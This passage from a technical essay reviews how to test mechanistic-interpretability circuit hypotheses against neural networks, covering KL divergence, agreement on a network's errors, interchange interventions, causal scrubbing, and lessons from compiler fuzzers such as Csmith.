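KL divergence suits this purpose because it needs no list of right answers and is never negative, so errors on different sentences can't cancel out. Conmy and colleagues called it the "least flawed of all metrics we tried", although it worked less well on one of their tasks. The average KL divergence can still be low when a few bad cases are averaged with many good ones.

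KL divergence can also flag differences that don't matter to the claim. One of the circuits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested completes a span of years with a later year. In the ten cases with the highest divergence, the circuit's top answer still matched the network's. These were mostly sentences with a late starting year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, paired with a patch sentence whose year ended in 01, which allows nearly every year. Such cases are evidence against a claim about the full distribution over years, but not against a claim about which year is most likely.

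Pinsker's inequality connects the two kinds of claim. If the divergence is D nats, the probability of any answer or set of answers can differ by at most √(D/2). The top answer therefore can't change as long as D is below g²/2, where g is the gap between the network's two highest probabilities. If the network gives Mary 0.9 and John 0.1, g is 0.8 and the top answer can't change at any divergence below 0.32 nats. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the limit falls to 0.005 nats. A tester could use g²/2 as a tolerance that varies with the input, much as Shi's does. This suggestion is an inference from software practice, and circuit researchers have generally reported averages or percentiles instead.

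### Solving the task or copying the network

A researcher can use any of the four measures to test whether the circuit can do the task or whether it does what the network does. The two tests give nearly the same result on inputs that the network gets right, but they differ on its mistakes, where a circuit that copies the network has to fail at the task.

Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers use "faithfulness" for both, and split it into two scores. For each circuit-finding method, they compute F for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them, and plot F against size. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is higher when circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and the line F = 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is larger when circuits score further above or below the network. A circuit with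 an F of 1.4 scores better than one with 0.6 on CPR, but the two are equally bad on CMD.

CMD is closer to what a differential tester wants, but it is calculated from F, so errors on individual inputs have already cancelled. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Under Mueller and colleagues' rule for calculating the area, the circuit with 1 per cent of the edges gets less than 1 per cent of the weight, while the complete network, which matches itself by definition, gets a quarter.

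Some researchers deliberately test only whether a circuit can do the task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a formal proof and selected circuits mainly by how often they still produced the correct step. This method shows which components are enough for the task but doesn't test whether the circuit explains the network's wrong steps.

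### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues separated the two questions by measuring agreement on the network's successes and failures separately. For each prompt they fix a list of candidate answers, and the choice of the network or the circuit is the candidate with the highest logit. They then report

A_ok = the share of prompts on which the circuit makes the network's choice, among those the network gets right;

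A_err = the same share, among those the network gets wrong.

When the network gives a wrong answer, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer. With more than two candidate answers, the circuit can disagree by giving either the correct answer or a different wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting these cases separately.

For the IOI task they ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, and it chose the wrong name on 884. They tested four circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the other prompts. One was the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand. The others came from ACDC, EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. The objective of all three methods is to minimise the KL divergence from the network's output, so none of them directly rewards correct answers. The table gives the results under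 mean ablation. The last column combines the two agreement rates, weighted by each group's share of the 100,000 prompts.

| IOI circuit | F | Agreement when the network is right (A_ok) | Agreement when the network is wrong (A_err) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
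| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

The manual circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on about 98,620 of the 99,116 prompts that the network gets right and about 134 of the 884 that it gets wrong. The overall agreement rate is high, at 98.8 per cent, but the disagreements are concentrated on the network's errors. These errors make up 0.9 per cent of the prompts and account for about 750 of the roughly 1,246 disagreements, or 60 per cent.

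Overall agreement also ranks the hypotheses badly. It puts the manual circuit slightly ahead of EAP-IG's, although the manual circuit reproduces far fewer of GPT-2 small's errors. A program that always gave the right name would beat both, with 99.1 per cent agreement, while reproducing no errors. Choosing between the two names by coin toss would reproduce about half the errors. The manual circuit reproduces 15.2 per cent, so it picks the correct name on almost 85 per cent of the prompts where GPT-2 small doesn't.

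The choice of ablation changes the figures but doesn't remove the gap. With resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduces 40.6 per cent of the network's errors, but its agreement on the other prompts drops to 91.2 per cent. With optimal ablation, it agrees on nearly all the prompts that the network gets right but on only 10 per cent of the errors. Edge Pruning's circuits have an almost perfect F of 1.002 under resample ablation but miss more than 80 per cent of the errors.

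Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. This "Docstring" network is wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit agrees with the network on 77.1 per cent of its successes and 35.8 per cent of its errors. Resample ablation shrinks the gap between these two rates from 41.3 to 8.2 points, but mostly because agreement on successes falls to 47.2 per cent, so a small gap counts in the circuit's favour only if both rates are high.

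EAP-IG's Docstring circuit is the exception to the overall pattern. Under mean ablation, it reproduces 69.4 per cent of the network's errors and 65.6 per cent of its successes. It also has the lowest F of the four Docstring circuits tested, at 0.651. Ranking those four by F under mean ablation gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by A_err, so the circuit with the highest F explains the fewest mistakes. Four circuits are too few to establish a general rule.

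The remaining tests used larger language models and tasks from MIB. Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, and Llama also did subtraction. These tests help to rule out the explanation that the IOI result occurred because the examples used to find the circuit contained very few errors. On the harder ARC questions, 38.4 per cent of the examples used to find Gemma's circuit were errors, yet the circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the correct choices and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones. Gemma's scores on this task were still close to ideal, with a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05.

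Rarity explains part of the IOI gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight while running ACDC on IOI prompts, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent. Agreement on successes fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

### Close calls

A defender of these circuits could object that networks tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied. Any circuit differs a little from its network, and a small difference can reverse a near tie. The low agreement on errors might then show only that errors tend to be near ties, and the circuit might agree with the network just as rarely on near ties that the network got right.

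Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct prompt whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's. The margin is the gap between the network's two highest candidate logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors and all but two of the Docstring errors.

On the IOI task, the objection explains little of the manual circuit's failure. Under mean ablation, the circuit agrees with the network on 94.9 per cent of the matched correct prompts and 14.8 per cent of the matched errors, a gap of 80.1 points, down only slightly from 84.3. The objection explains more of the failure of EAP-IG's circuit, whose gap falls from 57.4 to 39.5 points. In all twelve combinations of IOI circuit and ablation, the circuit still agrees with the network more often on correct prompts than on errors.

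The objection is much stronger on the science questions. With 2 per cent of the edges, Llama's circuit for the harder questions agrees with the model on 80.0 per cent of all correct prompts, but on only 46.7 per cent of those with margins similar to the errors'. It agrees on 54.9 per cent of the errors themselves, so close calls account for the whole gap. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remain after matching for margin in circuits with 5 to 20 per cent of the edges. Only 20 of the 56 errors on the subtraction task could be matched to correct prompts with similar margins, too few to settle the matter.

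A tester who sees low agreement on errors should therefore run the matched comparison before concluding that the circuit lacks a mechanism. Further evidence that the IOI circuit lacks one comes from Zhang and colleagues, who recovered most of the errors by restoring heads that the circuit leaves out.

High agreement on errors can also mislead. On the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to the logit of each answer letter in Qwen's circuit, without changing the circuit. Agreement rose from 38.5 to 62.8 per cent on errors and from 59.3 to 70.3 per cent on successes. The correction made the circuit's answers more like the network's without adding any of the computation that the circuit was missing. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

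## Comparing internal states as well as outputs

A hypothesis can give the same answer as the network on every input, including the ones the network gets wrong, and still be wrong about how the network reaches those answers. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, return identical sorted lists, so the lists alone don't show which one a program uses. Testers can seldom confirm a match on every input because they can run only a sample, but in modular addition they can run all of them.

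### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add, so a computer can run a small network on all of them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out its method, the "clock". In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found that some use a different method, which they named the "pizza".

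Both methods place each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number that the network settles on during training. The clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates: cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is on, and it can do that without multiplying. The logit for a possible answer c is

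clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) ).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every c and is never zero with an odd modulus, so it can't change which answer has the highest logit. The two methods therefore give the same answer on every pair in exact arithmetic.

The clock and the pizza differ in confidence. With a modulus of 59 and k = 1, the pizza's factor is 0.999 for 14 + 15 but only 0.027 for 0 + 29, because 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. Pizza networks handle opposite pairs by using several circles with different values of k.

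A tester who compared only the top answers would find that the clock matches a pizza network on all 3,481 pairs, and would wrongly accept it as a description of that network. Comparing logits would expose the mistake. Zhong and colleagues do this with a measure called distance irrelevance. It takes the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b and divides it by the spread among all pairs. A low value means the logit depends heavily on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

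Two other measurements involve the network's internal state. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b, the vectors that represent the two numbers. Changing either embedding has the same effect in the pizza method, which adds them before doing anything else, but the effects differ in the clock method, which multiplies them. Circle isolation deletes all but a few circles from the embeddings and runs the network again. With one circle left, the pizza network is 32.8 per cent accurate overall, and its accuracy falls to zero at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on a − b.

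| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The clock and the pizza can count as one mechanism or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together pick out one. On that view, the claim that a pizza network uses the clock is right in outline but wrong in detail. A test can decide whether the claim is true only if the claim specifies which intermediate values the network computes.

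### Swapping a variable in both systems

Zhong and colleagues designed their measurements to separate two algorithms they already knew. A more general test needs a hypothesis with intermediate variables and a claim about where the network stores each one. This location, called the site, might be the output of one attention head at one token position. Each test case consists of a base input, a source input and a site.

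1. Run both systems on the source input. Record the variable's value in the hypothesis and the activation at the site in the network.
2. Run both systems on the base input, but overwrite the variable and the activation with the recorded ones.
3. Let both systems finish, and compare their outputs.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If M is the network, H the hypothesis, S the site and V the variable, the condition is

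M( b; S ← S(s) ) = H( b; V ← V(s) )

for every base input b and source input s. The share of tests that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy. The network undergoes the same operation as in resample ablation. The difference is that the hypothesis changes too, so it has to predict the particular new output that the swap will produce.

This example adapts one from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. A network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that it computes A (whether the first number is greater than 3), B (whether the second is) and D (whether A or B is true), then outputs D, and that it does not use the third number.

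| Run | Input | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (5, 1, 7) | True | False | True |
| Source | (2, 6, 4) | False | True | True |
| Base with A from the source | (5, 1, 7) | False | False | False |

The network answers "true" on both inputs, but the hypothesis predicts "false" after the swap. Suppose the network actually finds the larger of the first two numbers and then checks whether it is greater than 3. Its answers match the hypothesis on every ordinary input. But if the site claimed for A holds the larger number, the swap replaces 5 with 6 and the network still answers "true", which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

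As described earlier, an ablated circuit runs the same heads no matter what the researcher says they do, so its output doesn't test that description. Swaps can expose a wrong description, because the predicted result of a swap depends on what the site is supposed to represent. The tester should include plenty of swaps that are meant to change the output, because a site with no influence passes every swap that is meant to leave the output unchanged.

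Exhaustive testing becomes harder, however. With a modulus of 113, there are 12,769 ordinary inputs, so each site has 12,769 × 12,769, or about 163 million, combinations of base and source, even if the tester swaps only one variable at a time. The generator therefore has to sample these combinations, even though it could run every ordinary input.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory behind these tests. It requires a map that translates the network's internal states into the hypothesis's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the hypothesis with it. Interchange tests check only part of this condition, because they compare final outputs but not the other intermediate states.

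### Generating every permitted swap

Causal scrubbing is the closest thing in interpretability to a fuzzer for internal states. Redwood Research wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps of internal activations that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is correct, rather than predicting how a swap will change the output.

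The three-number hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as the third number, can come from any input.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run, working backwards from the output. For the input (5, 6, 7), D is true, so it draws another input on which D is true, such as (2, 9, 1). A is false and B is true for that input, so for A it draws an input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (1, 8, 8), and for B one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 7, 3). It then fills in the irrelevant numbers at each step from further random inputs. The network's last stage receives activations from several unrelated inputs, but if the hypothesis is right, its output should still be "true".

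Redwood Research scores the result by average loss, the measure of error used in training. A score of 100 per cent means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0 per cent means it does only as well as the original would if scored against randomly shuffled correct answers.

They tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and for an opening bracket at the start, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding details of how the first two heads work gave a score of 88 per cent, and adding details for the third head instead gave 84 per cent. Adding both lowered the score to 72 per cent, in a test that combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

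Researchers tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. On this account, the heads continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. It scored 35 per cent. A revised account, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added other routes for information, scored 86 per cent.

A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, which makes the test harder. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no swaps and passes automatically. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the hypotheses are equally specific. One of the project's researchers later admitted not knowing what the percentages meant, and thought that even partly correct explanations might be useless for safety work. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publication, partly because of these results.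 Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on very small models, including networks trained on modular addition.

The running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because the method revisits a component for each path from that component to the output.

### Checking the intermediate values

Interchange tests and causal scrubbing both change the network's internal activations but compare only its outputs. In the three-number example, every swap of A would pass even if the site for A held the first number itself instead of just a true-or-false value. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should compare the intermediate values as well.

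They divide the network and the hypothesis into the same number of steps. Each step must have an abstraction function, which turns activations into the hypothesis's values, and a concretisation function, which turns those values back into activations. Their four axioms require each comparison below to succeed on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

| Axiom | What the tester runs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
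| 1. Prefix equivalence | Both systems from the input to the end of step i | Their intermediate values |
| 2. Component equivalence | Step i of the hypothesis, starting from the network's translated state | Their intermediate values after step i |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network with its first i steps replaced by the hypothesis's | The network's normal output |
| 4. Component replaceability | The network with only step i replaced | The network's normal output |

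Axioms 1 and 3 do not follow from the step-by-step versions, because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as half.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 assignments. The network was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas.

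In their account, the first layer gathers the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons each respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. They described the neurons in two ways, the simpler of which lists assignments that switch each neuron on. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that an assignment makes a neuron less active.

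| Neuron descriptions | Wrong pattern of active neurons | Wrong final output |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |

These figures are upper confidence limits on the error rates. The simple lists match the network's outputs better but its neurons much worse, so a tester who compared only outputs would pick the less accurate account of the mechanism.

Internal comparisons need an oracle too, and the result can depend on how strict it is. Palumbo and colleagues got a perfect match for the first layer when they ignored the order of the two terms in a clause, but an error rate of 84.9 per cent when they took order into account. Ignoring order is reasonable, since "x or y" means the same as "y or x" and the second layer hardly responds to the order.

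Palumbo and colleagues' test of the clock account from Nanda and colleagues, on the network with a modulus of 113, is harder to interpret. The account had no mismatches when they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. It failed on every input when they instead rounded the values from the middle step to one decimal place. Under the lenient rule, variation that never affects the answer doesn't count as a mismatch, but the internal test also becomes close to another test of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

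### When errors cancel

Causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that is wrong even about the network's outputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the task is to say whether two bits differ. The network returns the first bit, which is right half the time, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random. The network is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis scores 100 per cent.

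The same thing can happen when a network does better than chance. Suppose a network adds up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last number, scrubbing replaces that number with a random 1 or −1. The error is then 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 half the time, so the average error is still 2.

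Averaged circuit scores hide errors in the same way, and the post recommends the same remedy of judging each input separately. Taking the worst loss instead of the average would also expose both mistakes. A commenter objected that researchers sometimes want to explain only average performance, and a per-input test then penalises them for leaving out harmless noise. That is a fair defence of a claim about average performance, but not of a claim about how the network computes its answers.

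Cancellation is most likely when the network does its task badly. One network added four numbers perfectly in a fixed order. Across 24 hypotheses about that order, the scrubbing loss grew as the claimed order moved further from the real one.

Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, since it treats the same inputs as interchangeable under either description. Looking at individual results doesn't solve this problem, so the tester has to generate inputs that have one feature without the other.

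### Several explanations that all pass

More than one mechanism may get a perfect score on every swap. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted, with a total of 159 mappings that each had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

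Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

XOR may be so simple a task that it places few constraints on the explanation. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this: networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the number no longer clearly fell after four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody has enumerated the explanations of a language model, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

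Another reply is that a researcher may not need a unique explanation. If two accounts both predict what the network will do and how to change it, either may be good enough. That is enough for someone who wants to control the network, but not for someone who claims that it uses one algorithm rather than another. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, since Méloux and colleagues found that a simplicity criterion still left several candidates.

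Comparing more of the internal state may rule out more candidate mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They made 100 variants of each of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Their method tests whether internal representations are more similar between networks with the same algorithm than between networks with different ones. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01, while different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43. The method can show that two networks work differently without showing how either works, so it complements a test of a particular hypothesis.

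### Maps that can match anything

The network may also spread a variable across many neurons, so no single neuron or head is the right site. Researchers then use an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back to the original ones. The usual method, distributed alignment search, restricts the map to a rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the interchange tests pass as often as possible.

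The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be that simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, so a pizza network could pass as a clock network. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from the layer in question. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that output.

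Their non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so a perfect score could not be evidence that they used the proposed algorithm. The maps also matched the algorithm to trained Pythia models that were too small to do the task.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the general result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes non-linear representations found in small recurrent networks and a dispute over whether a model trained on the board game Othello contains one. It reports no known example, as of 2025, of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but if a linear map fails to find a variable,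 the model may still store it non-linearly.

Sutter and colleagues' results also suggest a careful way to use more complex maps. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy. The complexity a map needs may therefore be evidence about the network, even when the existence of a map is not. There is still no principled rule for how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

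### Fixing the sites and the map first

A researcher who reports the best of many sites and maps has in effect tested many hypotheses and kept the most successful one. Fixing the site and map before the test makes it possible for the claim to fail. The researcher can fit the map on one set of base and source inputs, freeze it, and test it on a second set. A map that has only memorised the first set will then do badly on the second.

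A flexible map can work on new inputs for the wrong reasons even after it is frozen, so the researcher also needs a control. One option, inferred here from Sutter and colleagues' experiment, is to repeat the whole fitting procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as well as the original network, the original score is not evidence for the mechanism.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why the control should go through the same fitting procedure. Eftekharizadeh tested whether a language model draws on the real cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. The cause was a planted sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, which made the models tested much more likely to choose that option. Eftekharizadeh chose the sites before looking at any intervention results, kept a separate set of test questions, and analysed them once.

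In the strongest case, a direction in one model's activations predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, changing the activations along this direction had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. Comparing against only the random direction would have made the result look much stronger than it was.

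A researcher who fixes the site may choose the wrong one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong alignments can miss a real causal structure. A discrepancy is therefore evidence against the combination of mechanism, site and map. The researcher can try another map, but has to test it on swaps that weren't used to choose it.

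## Generating inputs inside the domain of the claim

Circuit researchers usually draw test inputs from a few sentence templates, and a hypothesis that passes on those may fail on other wordings. A generator can supply much more variety, but some of its inputs will lie outside the domain of the claim, where a disagreement in outputs or internal states is not evidence against the claim. Compiler testers have faced the same problem since the 1990s.

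### Seven levels of C program

McKeeman's seven levels of test input run from noise to programs that resemble real code.

| Level | What the generator produces | What it tested or exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | Little beyond the stage that splits text into words. One compiler crashed because a line was too long for its buffer |
| 2 | Valid C words and spacing in random order | The reading of constants and the reporting of syntax errors. One compiler failed on 0x000001 if it had too many leading zeros |
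| 3 | Grammatical programs | The rest of the parser, although hardly any of these programs compile |
| 4 | Grammatical programs with declared variables and correct types | Some programs compile and run, so their output can be compared |
| 5 | Programs that obey every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most programs run, but many stop early, usually on a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | Differences that count as bugs |
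| 7 | Programs that fill in a partly written model program | Enough printed output to make differences visible, in code closer to what people write |

From level 2 upwards, the generator uses a stochastic grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability. One rule might replace "sum" with "sum + product". Because the replacement contains "sum" again, the generator could apply the rule forever, so the tester has to give enough probability to rules that end the expansion.

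At level 7, the tester also turns a customer's failing program into a template with gaps and generates many similar programs from it, instead of storing only the original. At every level, McKeeman's team also made tests by randomly adding or deleting a character or word. These altered programs often broke the rules of C, but they were more likely to crash a compiler.

### Programs with only one meaning

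The best-known successor to these generators is Csmith, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used to test 11 compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their first requirement was that every program have a single correct result, so Csmith's programs must not depend on undefined or unspecified behaviour. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as exceeding the largest signed integer, after which the compiler may do anything. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, where the compiler may choose.

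Csmith builds a program piece by piece:

1. It picks a construct from its grammar, using a table of probabilities.
2. A filter rejects constructs that don't fit the context, such as a "continue" statement outside a loop, and Csmith picks again.
3. It chooses the variables, functions and types that the construct needs, or creates new ones.
4. It updates its record of what each pointer may point to and runs safety checks. If a check fails, it throws the new piece away.

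Some hazards are hard to rule out while generating a program, so Csmith adds protection to the program's code. For example, it wraps arithmetic that might overflow in a function that prevents the overflow. The program prints one number computed from its global variables, and that number should be the same under all compilers that use the same integer sizes.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

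Yang and colleagues' second requirement was variety, which was sometimes inconvenient. About 10 per cent of Csmith's programs apparently never finish. Restricting the loops could have prevented this, but they preferred to keep the loops varied and stop long runs with a time limit. They also adjusted 80 probabilities by hand until the programs had a reasonable mixture of features.

Csmith guards every risky operation in the programs it generates, which eventually became a weakness. In 2019 John Regehr, one of its developers, ran a million tests overnight on the LLVM compiler without finding a bug. The guards tend to make the programs look alike and can prevent some of the compiler's optimisations from ever applying.

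CsmithEdge, an extension of Csmith, randomly relaxes some of the restrictions and removes arithmetic guards that turn out to be unnecessary. Some of the resulting programs have undefined behaviour, so separate tools detect and discard them. CsmithEdge exposed seven miscompilation bugs that intensive testing with Csmith had missed, five of them in GCC. It was slower, producing about 215 usable programs an hour compared with Csmith's 346.

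That figure depends on CsmithEdge checking for undefined behaviour only in programs on which the compilers disagree. A circuit tester could similarly draw sentences from a broad generator and check the domain only when the circuit and the network differ. This saves work when looking for discrepancies, but it would distort an agreement rate, because the sentences on which the two agree would include an unknown number from outside the domain.

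### Writing the domain down

An input outside the domain of the claim corresponds to undefined behaviour. For instance, a sentence with no names in it can't count against an account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Yang and colleagues could look up the 191 exclusions in a published standard. However, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that a circuit's task usually has no formal definition, and that researchers define it only through a dataset of examples.

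A researcher can narrow the domain of a claim after each failure. Suppose the claim is that GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name that occurs only once. A tester finds a failure with three names, and the researcher replies that the claim was about two. The tester then finds a failure with a passive sentence, so the researcher restricts the claim to the original 15 templates. When some of those sentences fail too, the researcher excludes the ones on which the network is unsure. Each restriction sounds reasonable, but the remaining claim is only that the circuit matches the network on sentences where a match has already been observed.

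Compiler practice suggests defining the domain before the test with a small program that labels each input "inside" or "outside" without running the network or the hypothesis. The label then can't depend on whether the two agree, and the tester can report how many generated inputs the program excluded. A researcher who adds a restriction after a failure has made a new claim, which needs to be tested on fresh inputs.

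Restrictions based on the network's answers need particular care. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) keeps only IOI prompts that the network gets right, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits only on such prompts. This is reasonable for studying how a network succeeds, but it excludes the prompts the network gets wrong, where Zhang and colleagues found that the IOI circuits agreed least with GPT-2 small.

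### A worked example with brackets

Suppose a network reads strings of opening and closing brackets, and researchers claim that it accepts exactly the well-nested ones, however deep. In fact it accepts them only up to depth four, where depth is the largest number of brackets open at once, so it rejects ((((())))), which has depth five. The network and the hypothesis both reject every badly nested string, so a generator can reveal the difference between them only if it produces well-nested strings deeper than four.

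Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bracket strings of length 20, 16,796 are well nested. This is a Catalan number, equal to the number of ways to place ten opening brackets among 20 positions (184,756) divided by 11. Of the well-nested strings, 9,842 go no deeper than four, and the other 6,954 expose the difference.

A generator could also write strings of any length from a grammar. With probability p it writes an opening bracket, a new string, a closing bracket and another new string, and otherwise it writes nothing. The probability p has to stay below one half, or the average length becomes infinite. If h(d) is the chance that a string goes no deeper than d, then

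h(0) = 1 − p and h(d) = (1 − p) / (1 − p × h(d − 1)).

The formula holds because a string within depth d is either empty or consists of an inner string within depth d − 1 and a following string within depth d.

| Generator | Chance that one string exposes the difference | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of length 20, all equally likely | 0.66% | 151 |
| Well-nested strings of length 20, all equally likely | 41.4% | 2.4 |
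| Well-nested strings of length 10, all equally likely | 2.4% | 42 |
| Well-nested strings of length 8 or less | 0 | Never |
| Grammar with p = 0.4 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Grammar with p = 0.3 | 0.83% | 120 |

A test with 100 uniform strings of length 20 has a 51 per cent chance of missing the difference. With ten well-nested strings of the same length, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. The grammar with p = 0.3 also generates only well-nested strings, but it does little better than uniform strings because most of its output is short and shallow. Strings of up to eight characters can never reveal the difference because they are too short to contain five nested pairs.

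The tester also needs badly nested strings, since the hypothesis predicts that the network rejects them. Uniformly random strings are weak tests of this prediction too, because about 82 per cent of them have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a network could reject those just by counting. The tester can make harder cases by swapping two brackets in a well-nested string, much as McKeeman's team altered single characters.

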